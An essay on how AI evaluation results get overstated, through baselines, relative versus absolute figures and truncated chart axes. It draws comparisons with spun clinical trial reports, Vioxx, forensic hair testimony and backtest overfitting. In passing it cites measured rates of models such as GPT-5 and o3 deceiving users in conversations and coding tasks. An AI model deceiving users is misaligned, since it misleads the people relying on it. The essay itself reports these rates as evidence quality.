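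Human baselines can exaggerate a model's safety as well as its capability. OpenAI used an expert baseline of 80% as a danger threshold for one of GPT-6 Astra's laboratory tests. If a developer recruits unusually good experts for such a baseline, more models will fall below it and look safe. The choice of experts therefore needs as much scrutiny in a safety claim as in a capability claim, where the concern is a weak baseline.

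### Halved, or one point lower

If a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, its developer can truthfully report the relative change (errors have halved) or the absolute change (the error rate is one percentage point lower). The developer could also say that accuracy rose from 98% to 99%, which sounds like hardly any progress.

"Halved" also doesn't show how few errors there may have been. If the error rate fell from 2% to 1%, a 100-item test had one wrong answer instead of two. A 1,000-item test had 10 instead of 20, and an unpaired comparison gives a z of 1.8, below the usual 1.96 threshold for significance.

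Absolute figures can also mislead, by making a large relative change look small. If the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed rises from 1% to 2%, a developer could describe this as a one-percentage-point change, although attackers now succeed twice as often.

OpenAI reported both relative and absolute figures for GPT-5. It said that the model's answers, when it reasons, were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of its predecessor, o3. A fall from 50% to 10% and a fall from 1% to 0.2% would both fit that description. For deception in realistic conversations, OpenAI gave the two rates, 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5, so readers can calculate that the drop was 2.7 percentage points, or 56%.

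The wording of a result can greatly change medical decisions. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* describes an experiment that asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman considering a drug. When told that the drug would cut her ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% of the doctors said they would take it, compared with 18% when the same benefit was described as a rise from 98% to 99% in her chance of avoiding such a death.

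The experiment does not isolate the effect of the relative figure. The first question left out the starting risk, so doctors who assumed it was high had good reason to say yes. The second question also referred to avoiding death rather than to the risk of death.

*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* cites systematic reviews which found that people perceive treatment effects as larger when they see the relative reduction. One review also found that people judged effects more accurately when they saw the percentage affected with and without the treatment. A model report can do the equivalent by giving the error rates being compared and the number of items.

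### The same gap on two axes

Take the two models from the earlier example, which scored 83% and 87%. Suppose a developer plots them as bars on a chart 10 centimetres tall that ends at 100%. The height of the bars depends on where the vertical axis starts:

| Axis starts at | Model A (83%) | Model B (87%) | B's bar compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 cm | 8.7 cm | 1.05 times as tall |
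| 50% | 6.6 cm | 7.4 cm | 1.12 times as tall |
| 80% | 1.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 2.33 times as tall |

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reports three experiments on how people read charts whose y-axis starts above zero. In the first, 40 people viewed bar and line charts and rated, on a five-point scale, how different the values were or how fast they were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0% raised the average rating by 0.36 points. The effect was similar for bar and line charts, although design guides often treat a truncated axis as more acceptable in a line chart.

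In the second experiment, some bars had a visible break or a faded base to signal that the axis did not start at zero, but these designs did not significantly reduce the ratings. With 32 participants and a P value of 0.05, this is weak evidence that such signals have no effect. In the third experiment, 25 people had to type in the values before giving a rating. A truncated axis did not lead them to overestimate the numerical difference, but the difference still seemed larger when more of the axis was missing.

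The samples were small, and the charts had no subject matter that might have helped people judge whether a difference was important. *Misleading graphs in context: Less misleading than expected*, a study of line charts with truncated axes, suggests a smaller problem. Correll and colleagues themselves reject the rule that every axis should start at zero. A chart of global temperature that starts at 0°F flattens a warming trend until nobody can see it. They advise designers to consider what size of difference is meaningful. For two test scores, that depends partly on the standard error of the gap, which neither a full nor a truncated axis shows by itself.

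Even an axis from 0% to 100% can mislead when a chart tracks scores over time. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so the slope of a line through them reveals little about the speed of progress. Suppose 40 items on a 100-item test require the model to read a graph. A model that learns to read graphs could gain 40 points at once, and the plot would show a sudden acceleration caused by the mix of items. The post is informal and Lizka disclaims any real background in statistics, but the argument doesn't depend on expertise. METR's time horizon has a natural unit, hours of human work, so it avoids this particular problem.

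### The GPT-5 launch charts

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream that included two faulty charts. The first showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for o3's 69.1% was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o's 30.8%, and shorter than the bar for 52.8%. GPT-5's best score was 74.9%, so its bar should have been only 8% taller than o3's. If GPT-5's bar was drawn to the same scale as GPT-4o's, it was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's.

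The second chart showed how often the models deceived users in coding tasks. It listed rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%, which fits the original bar. The error was therefore in the number, whereas the first chart had correct numbers and wrongly drawn bars.

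One of the errors worked against OpenAI, since the 50.0% label made GPT-5 look more deceptive than it was. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* says the second chart made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was, but the correction implies that GPT-5's short bar was accurate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that staff had been working late and were very tired. This is plausible, and nothing in the published record shows that anyone intended to deceive. OpenAI corrected the charts on its website, though the original video was still online when PC Gamer wrote about it.

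OpenAI's corrected programming chart came with a note that GPT-5's score covered only 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI describes these as a fixed subset that it had validated on its own infrastructure. Some observers suspected that it had left out the other 23 to lift GPT-5's score just above that of Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been between about 71.5%, if it had failed all 23, and about 76%, if it had passed them all. Even leaving the omitted tasks aside, a lead of 0.4 points was not good evidence that GPT-5 was better, because the unpaired standard error of the gap is about 2.8 points.

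Blockchain News' *Latest Analysis* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean of Google objected in February 2026 to an AI performance graphic whose axis did not start at zero, because it could make a change of about 1% look significant. This is a secondhand account of one complaint. The best-documented misleading comparison of that year is the GPT-6 Astra results table described earlier, which compared accurate numbers from two different harnesses.

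### What readers come to believe

Medical researchers have tested the wording of trial reports on clinicians, but the evidence on AI is less direct. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people the same AI test result in different wordings or charts and measures what they believe about the model.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested whether different messages about language models change what people believe about them. Presenting the models as companions affected the mental capacities people attributed to them. Presenting them as machines or tools did not, but it affected other attitudes, including trust in the models' answers. So descriptions of AI can change beliefs, though this experiment did not involve scores. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans watched news segments about AI with varying amounts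 of exaggeration. The experiment measured how credible they found the scientists, journalists and news sources, not how capable they thought the AI was.

Much of the public learns about test results from journalists, who can repeat or correct a developer's wording. Anthropic claimed "near-human levels of comprehension" for Claude 3 Opus, and Chan notes that an Ars Technica headline repeated "near-human". But *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading US newspapers, found that their coverage was generally cautious, and more positive only when no one except developers or vendors discussed their tools.

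Experience with a model may also limit the effect of a misleading number. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants judged whether faces were real with help from an AI that was either 60% or 90% accurate. The researchers told some participants the true accuracy and others the false figure. People agreed more often with the better AI even when told it was only 60% accurate, presumably because they could see how it performed. But participants who had the 90% accurate AI and were told the true figure were right only 65% of the time, so an accurate figure did not get them to rely on the AI enough. Someone who reads a model report before using the model can judge it only by the published figure.

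## How did medicine deal with overstated trial results?

Doctors usually depend on published trial reports to learn whether a drug works, and many have time to read only the abstract. Researchers have measured how often these reports overstate the evidence, and journals, regulators and legislators have tried several remedies.

### Spin in reports of null results

Researchers running a trial normally name a *primary outcome* in advance, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues studied how authors write up trials with a null result on this outcome. They define *spin* as reporting that, whatever the motive, stresses the treatment's benefit despite the null result or distracts readers from that result.

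From 616 reports of randomised trials that appeared in December 2006, they picked out the 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome and a null result. Two readers then checked each part of every report:

| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 | 18% |
| Abstract: results | 27 | 38% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 42 | 58% |
| Main text: results | 21 | 29% |
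| Main text: discussion | 31 | 43% |
| Main text: conclusions | 36 | 50% |

Spin was most common in the abstract's conclusions, the part a hurried reader is most likely to see. The 95% confidence interval for the share of trials with spin there runs from 46% to 70%. Identifying spin also takes judgement, so estimates vary between studies. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found at least one instance in 31 of 59 null trials from 2019 and 2020, or 53%. Spin had clearly not disappeared, but the two samples come from different fields and cannot show a trend.

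A randomised experiment tested whether spin changes what clinicians believe. The researchers took abstracts of cancer trials that had null results but spun conclusions, and rewrote them without the spin. They randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read a spun abstract and 150 to read a rewritten one. Those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous, so some may have noticed that something was wrong.

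In another experiment, an overstated conclusion had no significant effect on how primary care physicians rated the treatment's benefit when the abstract reported the primary outcome clearly. The difference was 0.07 points, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42. Stating the main result plainly may protect expert readers from an overstated conclusion, though neither experiment tested that directly.

Patients and caregivers seem easier to mislead than clinicians. In three experiments with news stories about drug studies, spin raised their ratings of the treatment's likely benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. The effect on the clinicians who read cancer abstracts was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

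Researchers also make the opposite mistake when a trial finds no significant difference, and claim to have shown that the treatment does nothing. In one sample of 94 trial reports covering 120 comparisons between treatments, the conclusions on 65 comparisons stated that there was no benefit, although the data showed only that the difference was not significant. Only three of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty when drawing conclusions.

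### Antidepressant trials in journals and at the regulator

Readers can detect spin only in published trials. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the problem of unpublished studies the "file drawer problem". In his worst case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must submit their trials, including those that failed, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's files therefore include trials that are missing from the journals. Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these files in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical literature for matching articles.

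In the published literature, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis, as summarised by American Medical News (2008). The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of these were published in journals. Of the other 36, 22 remained unpublished, 11 were published as positive, and only three were published without being presented as positive.

Missing trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to the gap. If journals had published the same 51 trials but described each as the FDA did, 37 of them, or 73%, would have looked positive. Leaving out failed trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it further to 94%. The comparison does not show whether companies withheld the missing trials or journals turned them down.

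Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published an update under the same title that examined newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's, but only seven of the 15 negative ones were. Reporting was still better for the newer drugs than for the older ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the trials' results. Drug research changed in many ways between the two periods, so the improvement does not prove that any particular reform worked.

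### Vioxx

Merck developed the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, published by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported a trial of the two drugs called VIGOR. It included 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, who were randomly assigned to one drug or the other and followed for a median of nine months. Rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar events, from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patient-years (100 patients followed for one year each).

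Patients on rofecoxib also had more heart attacks, but the article described heart attacks as "less common in the naproxen group", with a relative risk of 0.2. That figure was naproxen's risk divided by rofecoxib's. The relative risk for stomach events, 0.5, was rofecoxib's risk divided by naproxen's. Calculated in that same order, the heart-attack figure would have been above 4.

The VIGOR paper also described the difference in heart attacks between the two drugs as a reduction with naproxen. Naproxen may have prevented heart attacks, because it can hinder blood clotting and rofecoxib does not. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them. The study design also did not specify a separate analysis of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events.

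Three heart attacks were missing from the article, all among patients on rofecoxib. In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, in *Expression of Concern* (2005), published the counts with and without them. They divided the patients as the article had, according to whether a patient's medical history called for low-dose aspirin:

| Patients | Heart attacks in the article (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk (95% interval) | With the three added | Relative risk (95% interval) |
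|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17, 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20, 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Aspirin called for | 8, 0 | infinite (1.65 upwards) | 8, 0 | infinite (1.66 upwards) |
| Aspirin not called for | 9, 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12, 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Leaving out three heart attacks changed the overall estimate less than the framing did. The risk of a heart attack was about four times as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen without them and five times as high with them, and chance was an unlikely explanation in either case. With all the events included, patients on rofecoxib had 16 more heart attacks than those on naproxen and 21 fewer of the most serious stomach events.

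Splitting patients by whether aspirin was called for made the drug look safer for most of them. The article reported that the difference in heart attacks was not significant among the 96% who did not need aspirin. But the confidence interval for that group extended to a tenfold increase, so the data could not rule out serious harm. The editors concluded that leaving out the three events had also made the contrast between the two groups misleading.

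Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date it had set in advance. Such a cut-off normally protects against selective reporting, but in VIGOR the researchers kept counting stomach events for a month after they stopped counting cardiovascular ones, and the article did not mention this.

A memorandum of 5 July 2000 showed that at least two authors knew of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. Neither finding shows why the information was left out. Bombardier and ten other authors who did not work for Merck defended the article in the journal in 2006, and the editors stood by their criticism.

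The FDA already had the full count and posted a review listing all 20 heart attacks in February 2001. That September, it sent Merck a warning letter, objecting that the company's promotion of Vioxx played down the cardiovascular findings and presented the naproxen explanation without making clear that it was only a hypothesis. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a three-year trial found about twice the risk of heart attack and stroke with Vioxx as with a placebo.

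### Registration, checklists and results laws

A trial registry is a public database where researchers record their planned outcomes, with a date they cannot change. Anyone can then check whether a report emphasizes a different outcome. A 1997 US law created the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and medical journals later began to require registration for publication. Researchers can amend an entry, but the registry keeps the earlier versions. Registration also makes it public that a trial exists, so others can ask what happened to it.

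The Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), first issued in 1996, is a checklist of what a trial report must contain. For example, authors must fully define their primary and secondary outcomes, and disclose and explain any changes made after the trial began. They must also give each result as an estimated effect with a measure of its precision, such as a confidence interval. A diagram shows the number of participants at each stage, so readers can see how many dropped out.

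*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) extended the checklist to 30 items. A new section on open science covers registration, data sharing, and access to the protocol (the trial's written plan) and the analysis plan. A companion article, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, explains the reasons for the items.

Neither registration nor a checklist forces anyone to publish a disappointing trial. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. This requirement applies whether or not a journal accepts an article, and the government can fine sponsors for each day they are late.

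### The rule on drug advertising

Drug advertising in the United States is subject to a more detailed rule. Section 202.1(e) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Prescription Drug Advertising*, contains two lists of misleading practices. As an FDA page, *Laws & Regulations about Advertising & Promotional Labeling*, explains, advertisements that fit paragraph (6) are misleading, while those that fit paragraph (7) may be. Several of the practices have close counterparts in AI model reports, to which the rule does not apply:

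| Practice in a drug advertisement | Paragraph | Counterpart in a model report |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that a drug is safer or more effective than another without substantial evidence | (6) | Claiming a lead over a rival that chance could explain |
| Implying that a study reflects wider experience with the drug than it does | (6) | Claiming general expertise from a few tests |
| Drawing favourable conclusions from a study too weak in design or scope to support them | (7) | Claiming safety from a handful of failed attempts |
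| Leaving out the range of variation around an average | (7) | Giving a score without an error bar |
| Searching the data afterwards for findings that the study does not soundly support | (7) | Choosing the favourable setting after seeing the scores |
| Distorting differences in tables or graphs | (7) | Drawing bars out of proportion to the scores |

Paragraph (7) covers most of the statistical abuses, so the FDA has to judge whether each one misled readers in its context. Judging case by case makes sense because an average without a range is sometimes harmless, but it also makes it easier for an advertiser to argue that an ad wasn't misleading.

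The rule also requires "fair balance". An advertiser breaks this requirement by presenting a drug's effectiveness in greater scope, depth or detail, relative to its side effects, than the Code of Federal Regulations allows. A company cannot avoid the ban on unsupported comparisons by citing published reports, including journal articles that overstate their results. The rule does not cover the articles themselves. The FDA could object to Merck's promotion of Vioxx, but it had no such power over how the journal article on the VIGOR trial described the results.

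The FDA runs a programme called Bad Ad, which teaches doctors and other health professionals to recognise misleading promotion so that violations can be found. Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2026) describes the FDA's recent action against advertisements the agency considers false or misleading, and new rulemaking on how advertisements to the public must present risks.

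### Did the remedies work?

The best-known evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. All were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

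Selective reporting might explain the drop, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those measures as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, nearly the same share as before 2000.

But the switch to registration coincides exactly with the year 2000 in this sample, so anything else that changed around then could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin tested some alternatives. Placebo use hardly changed (60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones), and industry sponsorship would be expected to push results the other way. They could not rule out the institute's closer involvement in designing trials, or improvements in ordinary heart care, which make it harder for a new drug to show an added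 benefit. They state that their study does not allow causal conclusions.

Their tables raise a further doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Those researchers registered after their trials had started but before publishing. Registration could have stopped them from changing the primary outcome in response to the results only if they registered before seeing those results.

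Null results are common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%, showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. This makes the 8% less surprising, but it doesn't explain the earlier 57%.

*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* reports spin in the abstract's conclusions for 13 of 27 null acupuncture trials that were registered in advance (48%) and 17 of 26 that were never registered (65%). Spin was therefore 17 percentage points less common in the registered trials, but an approximate 95% interval runs from 9 points more common to 43 points less common. Researchers who choose to register may also be more careful writers, so even a clear difference would not prove that registration reduces spin.

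### Switched outcomes and the journals' response

Registration works only if somebody compares the report with the registry entry. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they listed the outcomes in the protocol or registry entry and looked for them in the article. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors disclosed the change, as CONSORT allows.

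The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without disclosing that these were new, or more than five per trial. All five journals officially endorsed CONSORT, yet 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that broke its rules. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each of the 58:

| Journal | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
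|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 (online) |
| *JAMA* | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The numbers for the first two journals are too small to rank them. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. Goldacre and colleagues thought both journals had misunderstood a standard they had publicly adopted.

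An undisclosed change does not always make a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in their primary outcome. Eight of the studies it covered examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and they found that it favoured significant results in about half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see every outcome the researchers had measured.

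Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol written before the trial began, so the team relied on the registry for the others. The team also disclosed two outcomes it had added to its own study after writing its protocol, as it was asking others to do.

Authors follow some parts of CONSORT more often than they used to. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, also a before-and-after comparison, the share of trial reports with a participant diagram rose from 17% before 2000 to 56% afterwards, and the share that stated a primary outcome rose from 77% to 100%. But authors do not always use the items they include. In a study of articles from five leading journals in 2014, 85 of 99 null results came with a confidence interval, but only 17 of the articles interpreted it. In 22 cases the interval did not rule out a clinically meaningful effect,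 and only four of those articles said so.

The causal evidence is stronger for the problem than for the remedies. Experimenters randomly assigned readers to abstracts with or without spin, so they can attribute the difference in readers' judgements to the wording. None of these studies of registration or CONSORT randomly assigned which trials had to follow the rules.

### What made the rules enforceable

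CONSORT was weakest where its only enforcers were the journals that endorsed it. A journal that had accepted a misreported trial also decided whether to print letters pointing out the misreporting. Two of the five journals that Goldacre and colleagues studied rejected every such letter. The researchers suggest changing how journals handle corrections and how CONSORT is enforced.

The FDA can make a company hand over its data before a drug goes on sale, so it does not have to infer from an article what was left out. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had required companies to submit them, and outsiders could compare the number of heart attacks in the VIGOR article with the number in the FDA's review. The advertising rule also lists prohibited practices and requires the company to support a claim of superiority.

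Lawsuits uncovered evidence that neither the regulator nor the journal had made public. The *New England Journal of Medicine* obtained the July 2000 memorandum only because lawyers suing Merck had subpoenaed it. Until then, the editors had believed that the authors learned of the three heart attacks too late to include them in the paper.

Even when the FDA had the data, corrections came slowly. It had the results of the failed antidepressant trials for years while doctors read journals in which nearly every trial had succeeded. Vioxx stayed on the market for more than three and a half years after the FDA posted data on all 20 heart attacks among trial patients taking the drug.

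## What happened in forensic science, finance and product testing?

Jurors in a criminal trial hear an expert describe the evidence once and usually have to take the expert's word for how strong it is. They can't look up the underlying data, as doctors who distrust a clinical trial report sometimes can.

### Hair comparison at the FBI

Until DNA testing of hair became routine around 2000, forensic examiners often used a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with hairs from a suspect. If the hairs looked alike, the examiner could properly tell the jury that the suspect might be the source. Nobody could say how strong that evidence was, because nobody knew how many other people had hair with the same features.

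FBI examiners regularly claimed more than microscopic hair comparison could support. After three men convicted partly on such testimony were exonerated, the FBI agreed in 2012 to review old cases with the Department of Justice, the Innocence Project and an association of defence lawyers. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) gives the first results. It covers 268 trials in which an examiner gave hair evidence against the defendant. The testimony included erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the 268 cases ended in a death sentence, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those. Nine of the defendants sentenced to death had already been executed. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, give a later count of 450 flawed transcripts out of 484,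 or 93%.

The reviewers looked for three kinds of error. Some examiners stated or implied that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else. Others gave a probability, or called a match rare, without data to support it. Still others cited their own experience, for example by telling the jury that they had examined thousands of hairs and almost never seen two people's hair look the same.

An "error" in this review was therefore an overstatement, not necessarily a wrong match. Cole and colleagues point out that the share of hairs that came from someone else could be anything from 0% to 100%. They suggest that the FBI's headline may have caused some confusion by saying only that testimony "contained errors".

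The examiners made errors less often in their laboratory reports than in testimony. The review found errors in 856 of 1,729 reports, or 50%. Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. But testimony is longer than a report, which gives more room for mistakes, and many of the reports may have come from cases that ended in guilty pleas. Outside researchers cannot settle the question because the FBI has not published the transcripts, the case names or a breakdown of the three kinds of error.

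Careful wording did not always protect defendants either. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to cases in which courts later exonerated the defendant. Where state or local examiners had linked the defendant to a hair, 61% of the cases involved only "appropriate" evidence, such as a statement that two hairs were "consistent". At the 1985 trial of Steven Avery, whose conviction was later overturned, the state's expert said that a hair on his shirt was consistent with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that a common source was only "not impossible". These cases show that an accurate phrase can accompany a false conviction when jurors have no way to judge its weight. They don't show how much the hair evidence swayed each jury, and Cole and colleagues lacked complete transcripts for most of them.

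### What a one-in-1,000 match shows

Suppose examiners did know how common the features were, and that someone who was not the source had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the crime-scene hair. The jury needs to know the chance that a suspect who matches is not the source. That is a different probability, so the match does not show that the suspect is 99.9% likely to be the source.

If 100,000 people in a city could have left the hair, one of them is the source and about 100 others match by chance. When nothing except the hair points to the suspect, the probability that the hair is the suspect's is 1 in 101, or about 1%. In general, a match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by 1,000, so the result depends on what the odds were before:

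| People equally likely to be the source before the comparison | Others expected to match | Probability that the suspect is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The 99.9% figure is right only if the other evidence had already made it 50% likely that the suspect was the source. Readers of AI test results can make the same mistake with a P value. If P is 0.001, two equally good models would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed once in 1,000 comparisons, but this does not make it 99.9% likely that one model is better.

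The table also assumes that examiners never make mistakes. If they wrongly declare a match for 1% of people whose hair differs, about 11 other people in a group of 1,000 will "match" instead of one. The examiner's error rate then matters far more than the rarity of the hair, and the probability that the suspect is the source falls from 50% to 8%.

### The science advisers' report

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) asked which forensic methods had known error rates. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), covers methods that compare features of two samples, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets. An addendum (PCAST, 2017) restates the report's central requirement for methods that rely on human judgement. The only way to establish that such a method works is to give many examiners realistic problems with known answers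 and count how often they are right. PCAST calls this a black-box test and says that experience, professional certification and good manuals cannot replace it.

| Method | Evidence PCAST found |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Clear evidence that it works |
| Fingerprints | Clear evidence that it works |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Tests of a limited range of samples |
| Matching ammunition to a particular gun | One well-designed study, which needed repeating |
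| Bite marks, shoeprints and hair | None |

In many firearms studies, the gun that fired each bullet was always among the choices, so an examiner could find it by elimination. PCAST reports that such studies understated the rates of false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100.

The Department of Justice relied on similar evidence when it defended hair comparison as "valid and reliable". In one study it cites, an examiner correctly matched 100 hairs to 100 known samples. If every hair came from one of the sampled people, as seems likely from these numbers, the study shows little about how examiners perform when police have the wrong suspect.

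In a 2002 FBI study of hair comparisons from casework, DNA showed that 11% of the hair pairs that examiners had found indistinguishable came from different people. PCAST calls this error rate "stunningly high", but the share of matches that are false depends on how often police have the right person as well as on how often innocent people match. If examiners always recognise a true match and police had the right person in half of all comparisons, an 11% share would mean that about 12% of wrong suspects matched. If police were right 80% of the time, it would mean that about half of wrong suspects matched. A low share of false matches can therefore result from good police work even when the test is poor.

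The Department of Justice argues that a match between hairs from different people is not an error, because the hairs can be so similar that examiners cannot tell them apart with this method. This may be fair to the examiner, but a false match misleads the jury whether it comes from a mistake or from the method's limits.

Prosecutors objected to the report. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 district attorneys, wrote to President Obama of its "substantial concern" about the report's logic. The Department of Justice said that PCAST had overlooked many published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST then invited everyone to submit such studies. It considered more than 400 papers from 26 respondents, but had already reviewed most of the papers. In December the Department said it had no further studies to offer.

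A committee of fingerprint specialists made a better objection. It accepted black-box tests but feared that they would use up the money needed to replace human judgement with objective measurement. PCAST agreed that more black-box tests were a low priority for methods that had already passed them, but not for methods without a known error rate. A committee that covers hair analysis admitted that the method's error rate was unknown, but argued that this did not make the discipline less scientific. PCAST replied that the unknown error rate was the central issue.

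The report did not bind prosecutors or courts, as Amie Ely pointed out on the website of the National Association of Attorneys General.

New rules on wording addressed a narrower problem but went further in practice. According to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony* (2015), FBI hair examiners had no written standards for explaining their results in court until 2012, and the FBI then began writing such standards for 19 disciplines. The Department of Justice also proposed uniform language for its laboratories. It tells examiners in the supporting document on hair that the science does not support naming one person as the source, attaching a statistical weight to a match, or claiming a zero error rate.

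Such rules would prohibit the worst statements in the FBI transcripts. But they still allow an examiner to say that the suspect could be the source, whether there are ten possible sources or ten million. Removing numbers may not make the testimony less persuasive, either. Cole and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges and jurors found hair evidence more convincing when the expert described it in words rather than numbers.

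### Trading strategies that fit the past

In finance, the evidence for a trading strategy is often a *backtest*, a calculation of what the strategy would have earned on past prices. Researchers commonly summarise it with the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. *Backtest overfitting* happens when someone tries many strategies and picks the one that best fits past prices, including chance patterns that will not recur. The chosen strategy then does worse with real money, for the same reason that the best of 27 model versions does worse on new test items.

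If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of producing a given Sharpe ratio, the best of ten independent ones has about a 40% chance, as *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) calculates. A longer price history reduces the problem. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) quotes a theorem by Bailey and colleagues on how many years of prices are enough to keep the best of N worthless strategies from reaching a Sharpe ratio of E on average:

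years = 2 ln N / E²

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, the formula gives 4.6 years for ten strategies and 13.8 years for a thousand. Unlike AI evaluators, who can write more test items, traders cannot create more historical data.

Researchers have therefore developed corrections such as the *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which raises the threshold for statistical significance to account for how many strategies the researcher tried and how far the returns depart from a normal distribution. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes this correction and warns that the same strategy can get materially different Sharpe ratios from different backtesting software, much as an AI model's score can change with the evaluation harness.

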